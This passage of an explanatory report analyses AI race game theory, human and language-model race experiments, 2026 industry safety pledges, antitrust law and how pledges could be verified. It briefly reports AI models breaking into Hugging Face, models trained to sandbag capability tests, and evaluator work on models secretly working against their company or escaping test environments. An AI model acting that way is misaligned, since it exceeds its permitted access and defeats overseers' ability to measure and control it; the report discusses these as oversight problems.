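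Profit is also a poor guide to how much danger is acceptable. With a hazard of 0.4 per period, the chance of a catastrophe within the first period of racing is 33%. Both companies still race, and neither would want a common rule on speed, because it would lower the value of its business from 0.417 to 0.4. The companies do not count the deaths and losses of everyone else. Counting them could make the case for slowing down overwhelming, but a government or some other outside party would have to press it.

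Cooperation between companies can also be unsafe. If they are patient enough and the hazard is low enough, they can earn more by taking turns advancing into dangerous territory than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that taking turns in this way can be an equilibrium in part of the middle range, though not at the example's discount rate.

The model has only two companies, and no newcomer can enter. Safety progress also comes from outside the companies, so neither can speed it up by spending more on research or leave that spending to its rival.

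### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make companies more willing to cooperate in any race of this kind. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They start from a table like the ones for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival's restraint. The company restrains itself if

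*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is its payoff when both restrain themselves, *b* when it does so alone, *c* when it cuts safety alone, and *d* when both cut safety. This gives five conditions that favor cooperation. The first is trust, meaning a high *p*. The others are a high *a*, a high *b*, a low *c* and a low *d*.

In the stag hunt described earlier, these payoffs are 3, 0, 2 and 1, so restraint is the better choice for a company only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will also show restraint. The next table shows how far that threshold falls if one payoff changes by half a point.

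| Condition in Askell and colleagues | Change in payoff | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: mutual restraint is worth more | *a* from 3 to 3.5 | 40% |
| Low exposure: restraint alone costs less | *b* from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage: cutting safety alone is worth less | *c* from 2 to 1.5 | 40% |
| Shared downside: mutual cutting is worth less | *d* from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

Many measures change two payoffs at once. A fine of half a point for cutting safety lowers both *c* and *d*, which reduces the confidence a developer needs in its rival to 25%. Customers who pay half a point more for safe products have the same effect by raising *a* and *b*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by cutting safety even if it trusts its rival not to, and a fine changes its choice only if it is more than one point.

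Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a company shows that it trusts its rival more, the rival has reason to trust it more in return, and distrust can grow in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, since a misread signal could otherwise cause a lasting breakdown. A threat to race forever after any breach allows no forgiveness, which is harmless in a theoretical model where nobody makes mistakes. But real companies would have to judge whether a rival's surprising new AI system was a breach or a lucky discovery, and they could get it wrong.

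Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when companies interact repeatedly, and warn that single-round payoff tables make cooperation look less likely than it is. But they add that the race becomes more like a single round if AI advances very quickly or in sudden leaps. A company that gained the equivalent of ten years' progress at once would have little to fear from rivals who started racing afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out by assuming that both companies have the same top speed.

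Experience in other industries suggests that self-regulation works better when a government backs it. Askell and colleagues compare two American programs: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants for the industry, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. They report that observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. One possible reason is that it has an agreement with the federal regulator, which can impose meaningful sanctions. They also think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety largely because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive.

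Like Fudenberg and Koh, they mostly model companies as caring only about profit. They call this a kind of worst case because, they argue, other motives, such as a wish to benefit people, will rarely work against responsible development. That seems right for most companies, but it may not hold for a developer that wants AI to replace people or wants power for itself.

### When developers copy whoever does best

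The companies in these models calculate the best reply to each other. In evolutionary models, developers instead copy those who are doing well, and occasionally try something else. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a population of developers who meet in pairs to race for a large prize. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which costs money, or ignores them and moves 1.5 times as fast. Ignoring them risks a setback that wipes out the developer's gains.

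The outcome depends on how soon the prize can be won. In the early case, the race takes 100 steps and the prize far outweighs the income earned along the way. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer finishes 1.5 times as fast, so in the time a safe developer takes to finish, it gets the equivalent of 1.5 prizes against a safe rival and 0.75 against an unsafe one, before allowing for setbacks.

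Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of a setback is above 33%, because 0.5 is then more than 0.75 × (1 − risk). But safe behavior spreads only if it also does better on average against a mixture of safe and unsafe rivals. For an even mixture, the risk has to be above 78%, so that 0.25 is more than 1.125 × (1 − risk). Between 33% and 78%, developers drift into unsafe behavior although all of them would gain from safety. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation is useful there.

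Retaliation does not help in this early case. Han and colleagues include developers who begin safely and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. Such a developer falls half a step behind before it responds, and at equal speed it never catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the response is immediate and the race has no finish line. The threat of renewed racing is therefore weaker when rivals have less time left to carry it out.

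If the prize is very distant (a million steps in the example), the income from each round matters more than winning. Safe developers and those who copy their rivals then take over at a setback risk of 60%, although unsafe developers dominate the short race at that risk. When the setback risk is low, Han and colleagues even recommend encouraging developers to take more risks in a long race. However, they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which doesn't measure what the public would gain or lose.

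In that model, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same race on networks, where developers compete only with those they are linked to. The results barely change on a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of rivals. But when a few developers have very many rivals and most have only a few, unsafe behavior becomes less common for almost all combinations of risk and speed. The effect is stronger if a developer's rivals also compete with each other.

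Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that influencing a few well-connected developers may be enough, since others will copy them. This could apply to the wider AI industry, which has many small companies around a few large ones. It is less helpful for the frontier, where only a handful of companies all compete with each other, whereas the simulations had 100 to 1,000 developers.

### People in a race game

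In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 341 participants online to play a version of this race, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine.

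Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with 60%, and 7 with 90%.

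Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The two groups barely differed, and people often chose Unsafe even at 90%. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others.

The evolutionary theory is poor at predicting what people did here. At its main setting, it predicts unsafe choices 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% of the time when it is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han get closer by assuming that players copy success less reliably and change strategy at random more often, but they chose those values to fit the results.

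Looking through the data afterwards, they found that people tended to do what their rival had just done. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high after the rival made an unsafe choice as after a safe one. The type of analysis they had planned in advance gives an estimate less than half as large, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind makes people act less safely. The effect is clear only when both players had just chosen Safe, and only in one version of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these patterns establishes a cause, since earlier choices also determine who is ahead.

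If companies match each other in the same way, a single safe or unsafe choice could spread. But the participants were individuals playing a short game for points. They could not talk, sign agreements or call in an inspector, and they saw exactly what their rival had done in every round. Only a winner who had taken risks could suffer the setback, so nobody could lose everything because of a rival's carelessness. The experiment therefore leaves out the shared danger that makes the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's paper hold back.

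### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human participants over the first five rounds of the two-player game.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

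The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, falls between the other two Gemini models. The averages don't show differences in how the participants played. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while people differed widely from one another at every level of risk. GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to that of people, but it comes from a different mix of strategies.

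Pham and colleagues found that a model made unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points more often when told that the head of the company it represented liked taking risks than when told that the head avoided them. The risk attitudes that people reported before the game were almost unrelated to how they played. A model's score in this game is therefore weak evidence of any stable preference for safety.

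Such models may also not understand the game well. Pham and colleagues separately tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated the expected payoff correctly 17% of the time.

The experiments also included races with three, four and five players, which bear on the prediction that more competitors mean less safety. As the number of players grew, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily. This is not a clean test of the prediction, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players.

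## What have the leading developers agreed so far?

The leading AI companies have agreed on several sets of safety standards, most of them since September 2026. They have not agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, although the heads of some companies have called for such a limit.

| Date | Step | Who took part | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies | Only if a model crosses a danger threshold that its own developer set |
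| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | More than 1,200 employees | Requested |
| September 2026 | Evaluator pledges | Anthropic, OpenAI | None |
| September 2026 | Plan for a standards authority | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None |
| November 2026 | Paris call | Ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI | None |
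| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | None |

### From Seoul to the employees' letter

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks and an explanation of how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

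As written, this is the strongest promise in the table, because it would make a company stop. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its own models cross them, and the commitments include no penalty. A company that sees a rival close behind can also rewrite its framework. The commitments did help make such frameworks normal.

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", went further and called for international coordination to slow automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research themselves. Such research could greatly speed up progress, since each new model would help build the next. The signatories work for rival companies and cannot commit their employers to anything, but their letter shows that many people at those companies would welcome a common rule.

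### Amodei's essay and the replies

On September 12, 2026, just after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger of AI to humanity, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei made three proposals. First, frontier companies should give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to monitor safety practices. Second, the companies should coordinate with each other, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. He hopes they will establish "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, the democracies should seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

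Amodei ranks the possible international agreements from the easiest to the hardest:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. tests of every model before release, possibly through a global standards body
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves
4. a slowdown of AI development as a whole, or even a pause

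The first two are standards and the last two are limits on speed, which Amodei expects to be the harder subject. He argues, though, that a country loses little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. In Gan's model, a delay that applies to everyone leaves each company's chance of winning the prize unchanged, which supports his argument. But this only works if everyone slows down, and the pace of research inside a data center is harder to observe than a missile silo.

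OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei within days but described pacing differently. He wrote that progress would remain rapid and should be slower than it could be, because "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". (A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.) In Altman's description, companies slow down because safety work takes time and computing power, whereas Amodei also wants to limit the rate of progress itself. The two approaches can lead to different results. Gan finds that when safety spending rises, racing companies put more of their remaining computing power into capability research.

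Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also said development needed to slow down. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, has called for international standards. But he stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). His support therefore does not commit Google to a slower pace.

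Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more reluctant. He had questioned the need for new AI rules and openly opposed a regulator that the White House was considering. Meta is second in two of the four rankings given earlier, close enough to overtake a leader that slows down. Under an agreement without Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore still face a close rival of the kind that leads the front-runner to cut safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

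Only the proposal on evaluators led to an immediate promise. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its rivals did, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, objects that such outside checks remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies settle and publish the details. According to the Los Angeles Times, Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, considers the larger plan for a slowdown possible in theory but the necessary cooperation between companies and countries "highly unrealistic".

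### A standards authority without the government

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun to discuss a joint standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

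They originally wanted the government to be involved. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, relays more of The Information's reporting. The White House had drafted an executive order for a regulator that government and industry would run together. That plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on industry standards before the government did anything further.

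The authority's main tasks would be to support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners have not decided whether it should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some planners doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models.

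The companies based their plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American brokerage firms, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. FINRA can fine or expel its members, most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies have not said how their authority would enforce anything, and no law would require a developer to join. In these respects it looks more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program than the nuclear industry's institute, which is backed by a federal regulator.

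Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably not be part of the first round of evaluations. The authority could include them later if their models reached a capability threshold that it would set. Until then, a standard that delays the three founders would not delay Meta or Moonshot, whose models match the best on some tests.

The planners have discussed well-known people for the top positions, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organization METR. The planners had not yet approached everyone they were considering. The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December, but they were still within their schedule.

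### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed it, although they had opposed the earlier regulator. At the White House, Zuckerberg spoke of the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

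Gan describes four layers of control that each company promises to set up:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as hacking and biology
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work
3. an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
4. an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the results

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards.

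No law requires the developers to do any of this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and it includes no penalties. It leaves open the possibility of later legislation, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Policing each other would be difficult, since no company has to publish its audit results.

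The White House set up a task force to carry out the accord, and the task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3, the task force met representatives of the six companies, who agreed to the first deadlines, which appear in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
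|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce how they will introduce internal controls on alignment |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's models did this when they broke into Hugging Face in July. But the deadlines leave a lot for each company to decide. The standards are internal, and the board review is only an aim. The auditors are also due a month before the standards they might use to judge a company.

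Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes reporters at the news site Semafor, who still call the accord nonbinding but think the December meeting "adds heft" to it. Companies now have deadlines that outsiders can hold them to, and missing one would be easier to notice than breaking a vague promise.

The deadlines do not apply to the evaluator pledges that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September. A company could presumably satisfy the accord with an auditor who visits occasionally and sees much less than an employee would.

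### Pledges in Paris and London

Anthropic and OpenAI also joined the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November, along with eight other companies and six governments, including those of Canada and France. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down their systems when things go wrong. They also agreed to disclose their models' risks and follow common technical standards.

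The promise to shut systems down directly concerns human control, but it can help only while people can still shut them down. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China have not signed the declaration, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

On December 4, King Charles III hosted executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies at Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, ten guidelines for responsible AI. One is that humans must always remain in control, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The National reports that the guidelines are not meant to shape future regulation. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to win a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

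A company gives up little by supporting human control as a principle. The models in the previous sections concern what a company does when maintaining that control would slow it down or reduce its market share, and the principles don't cover that case.

### Why the accord does not slow the race

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord and concludes that the companies would race as fast as before. Each can still decide how much computing power to put into capability research, and each still gains as much by arriving early. The audits could make AI safer if they led companies to do more or better safety research, but racing companies would undo part of the gain by speeding up. A law that made the four layers compulsory would still let each company choose its own speed.

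A voluntary pledge on speed would fail for a different reason. Suppose the three companies in Gan's model promise to keep to the slow pace that is best for the group, and one secretly raises its research share to 7.7% while the others keep their word. The breach figures in this table follow from Gan's formulas.

| | All three keep the pledge | One company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| That company's research share | 0.06% | 7.7% |
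| Its takeoff period | 69 months | 30 months |
| Its chance of winning the prize | 33% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 6% | 22% |

A company that cheats raises the expected value of its outcome by about 70%, even after accounting for the greater chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything. It gains most of the prize, while the other two companies bear most of the added risk. All three have the same incentive to cheat, so none can rely on the others to keep the pledge.

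If only one company kept such a pledge, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies can respond to a breach immediately, a voluntary pledge can last if the danger is high enough. A pledge on speed therefore needs a way for companies to notice quickly when a rival breaks it, and the accord does not provide one.

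### The accord as a first step

The accord could make AI safer even if it does not slow the race. Gan's model does not measure how well auditors or board committees work, so it cannot rule out that they would catch serious mistakes. An auditor who discovers that an AI system can escape from its test environment may prevent an accident however fast development is. Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies can sustain a slower pace more easily if safety progress is faster.

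The accord could also prepare the way for a rule on speed. Such a rule would require people inside each company who know its systems, and auditors are a start. Those who already check whether a company monitors its models could later check how much computing power it devotes to capability research. The accord also covers Meta and xAI, which the plan for a standards authority does not yet include.

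Regular meetings may help companies trust each other. That could be enough if the race is a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement would also need penalties.

A weak agreement could also take the place of a stronger one. 李 reports a similar concern about the planned standards authority from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. This person's view is that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up new bodies without solving the problem. Voters and legislators who believe that six companies have dealt with the risk may stop asking for a limit on speed.

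### Why competition law matters

An agreement on speed could also be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those that fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

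Suppose three companies agree to delay their next models by six months. Customers who would have paid for a better model in January would have to wait until July, and no company could win them over by releasing early. A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output, like three carmakers agreeing to build fewer cars.

The American government has gone to court before over an alleged agreement to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, claiming that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled that year. The alleged agreement delayed a technology that protects the public, whereas AI companies would slow down to protect the public.

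But a court might not accept safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court replied that the Sherman Act does not allow judges to ask whether competition itself is good or bad. AI companies that defend a slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would have to overcome a similar objection.

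The developers could argue that slower research does not reduce what they sell. In Gan's model, the common rule raises the share of computing power that serves customers from 45% to about 95%. Customers could use existing models much more, but would wait longer for better ones. Gan points out that his model leaves out prices and demand, so it cannot show whether customers would be better off.

Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend legally than agreements on speed. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying research ventures and standards development by the rule of reason. A standards organization qualifies only if its procedures are open and balance the interests of those affected, which may be hard to show for a body that three market leaders control. The act protects the organization but not the companies that take part in it. Even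 the meetings that the accord requires may raise legal concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites. This difference in legal risk may be one reason companies have so far agreed on standards but not on speed.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wants the US government to give frontier companies a waiver from antitrust restrictions. His plan includes joint limits on the rate of progress, the part most likely to break the law. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

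Both can be right because they concern different kinds of action. The Sherman Act's rule on restraints of trade applies to agreements, so a company needs no exemption to test its models more thoroughly, give evaluators access or slow down on its own. It may need an exemption to promise its rivals that it will slow down if they do.

Companies can sometimes coordinate without promising each other anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rivals hold back because each can see what the other is doing, and courts generally do not treat such parallel behavior as an agreement. But a public offer to slow down if others do is legally riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has brought cases against companies for inviting rivals to collude even when no rival had accepted.

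Critics fear that a waiver would protect the companies that are already ahead. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", and points out that they all come from one country. Gomez has a commercial interest because Cohere competes with these companies, but his worry could still be right, since a leading company can afford to spend millions on tests that a newcomer cannot. 李 reports the same concern about the standards authority, especially among people who fear for developers of open models.

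But keeping out newcomers might make the race less dangerous. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that adding a company does not itself add danger if all of them keep to the same speed. A waiver that shut out competitors could therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe while raising prices and leaving decisions about a powerful technology to a few companies.

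A narrower waiver could avoid some of this harm. Gan distinguishes agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. A government could let companies coordinate on when they train and release new models, but still prohibit them from discussing prices or dividing up customers. It could also give smaller developers and the public a say in the rules. However, an American waiver would not protect the companies from competition authorities elsewhere, such as the European Commission, or slow down a Chinese developer outside the agreement.

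## Could rivals check that a developer keeps its word?

How easily rivals could notice a broken pledge depends on what the developer promised. Outsiders can count chips fairly easily, but finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Nobody has a good measure of how well safety research works.

### What each promise requires outsiders to see

| Promise | What outsiders must observe | How a developer could cheat |
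|---|---|---|
| Limit total computing power | Chips, data centers and electricity | Use undeclared chips |
| Limit the share for capability research | The purpose of each job the chips run | Relabel research as safety work or customer service |
| Limit how capable its models become | Test results of unreleased models | Train a model to do badly on the tests |
| Keep the risk of catastrophe low | The quality of its safety work | Talk the assessors round |

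Total computing power is the easiest of these to measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect computing power and distinguish training a model from running one. But the total is a poor measure of how fast a company is developing AI, because the company can switch the same chips from serving customers to training a new model.

A developer could hide research in the work its chips do for customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the AI Futures Project published soon after the employees' letter of July 2026, describes two such loopholes. A developer could let another company use its models to produce training data and then take the data back, or it could train new models on records of what its customers did. In both cases the chips did serve a customer, so the AI Futures Project would forbid developers to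 buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, and would have auditors check.

Safety research and capability research are even harder to separate. A method that makes a model follow instructions more closely can make it both safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, and suggests that companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, with a few exceptions. Any capability research that a company counted as safety research would then help its rivals as much as the company itself. But safety researchers might keep the company's best methods out of their experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the results less useful.

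A developer can shorten its takeoff considerably by labeling a small amount of capability research as safety research. Under the common rule in Gan's earlier model of three companies, each devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and 0.06% to capability research. If one of them uses a tenth of its safety budget for capability research but reports it as safety research, it does about nine times as much capability research as the rule allows. By Gan's formula, its takeoff period then lasts about 50 months instead of 69.

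Outsiders can test an unreleased model's capabilities if the company lets them. But the company could train the model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on tasks like those in the tests, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of sandbagging.

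But even an honest developer may not know how capable its model is. METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests were no longer informative. According to METR, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small size and the way it framed the questions, and that the report did not adequately support its claim about risk.

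The quality of safety work is the hardest thing to check. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company must make its final model 57 times less dangerous than it would be without safety research. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, this takes about 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and 34 months if the research is half as productive. An auditor who only counts chips would see no difference between the two cases.

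### How long cheating can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh also study a case in which each company's new models stay hidden from its rival for a fixed time, or lag, before release. A model earns money and adds to the hazard only after the lag.

Suppose two companies have promised to keep to the safety threshold, and one secretly starts developing at full speed. Its rival finds out when the first of the faster models comes out. The rival then speeds up too, but its own faster models take just as long to reach the market. By then the cheat has a lead, which it keeps because both companies now move at the same speed.

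Whether this pays depends on how the value of cheating compares with the value of continued pacing. Take the same numbers as before, with an α of 2, a β of 1, a safety speed of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, and set the hazard at 0.75 per period, halfway between the two cutoffs. Pacing is worth 0.4 times current profit per period. Until the rival's faster models arrive, the cheat's profit grows at a rate of 1.5, because it gains 2 from its own progress and loses 0.5 from its rival's. Discounting and the hazard reduce the value of future profits at a combined rate of 3.75, so the net rate is 2.25. Once the rival's faster models are out, profit grows at a rate of only 1, and the net rate is 2.75. For a lag of *L* periods, cheating is worth

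(1 − e^(−2.25*L*)) / 2.25 + e^(−2.25*L*) / 2.75

The first part is what the cheat earns before its rival's response takes effect, and the second is what it earns afterwards. The table again assumes that a period is ten years.

| Lag | Earned before the response | Earned afterwards | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.400 |
| 1 year | 0.090 | 0.290 | 0.380 | 0.400 |
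| 2.7 years | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 5 years | 0.300 | 0.118 | 0.418 | 0.400 |

Pacing can therefore last only if models stay hidden for less than about 2.7 years. At that limit, a company that cheats gains a lead that makes its profit 14% higher than if the companies had raced side by side from the start.

The limit on the lag rises steeply with the hazard, from about 11 months at a hazard of 0.6 to about six years at 0.9. Below the lower cutoff of 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff of 1, pacing can last however long models stay hidden, because racing ahead is too dangerous to benefit a developer even if its rival never responds. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

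These times are not forecasts. If everything in the example happened ten times as fast, so that a period lasted one year, the limit at a hazard of 0.75 would be just over three months. Hidden AI models can also do damage before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in, but the calculation treats them as harmless until then.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator. In their model, this information helps companies respond in time, which makes cheating less attractive. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, such information can make a race more dangerous.

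### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can see models and experiments months before the public does. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

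UA.News reports that METR is the only outside evaluator with this level of access at Anthropic. Others, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

People with METR's access could notice a large undeclared training run, a model much stronger than anything on sale, or a safety team that exists mainly on paper, but they could easily miss something smaller. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

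OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, but gave them much less freedom. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It had proposed a broader survey.
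- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
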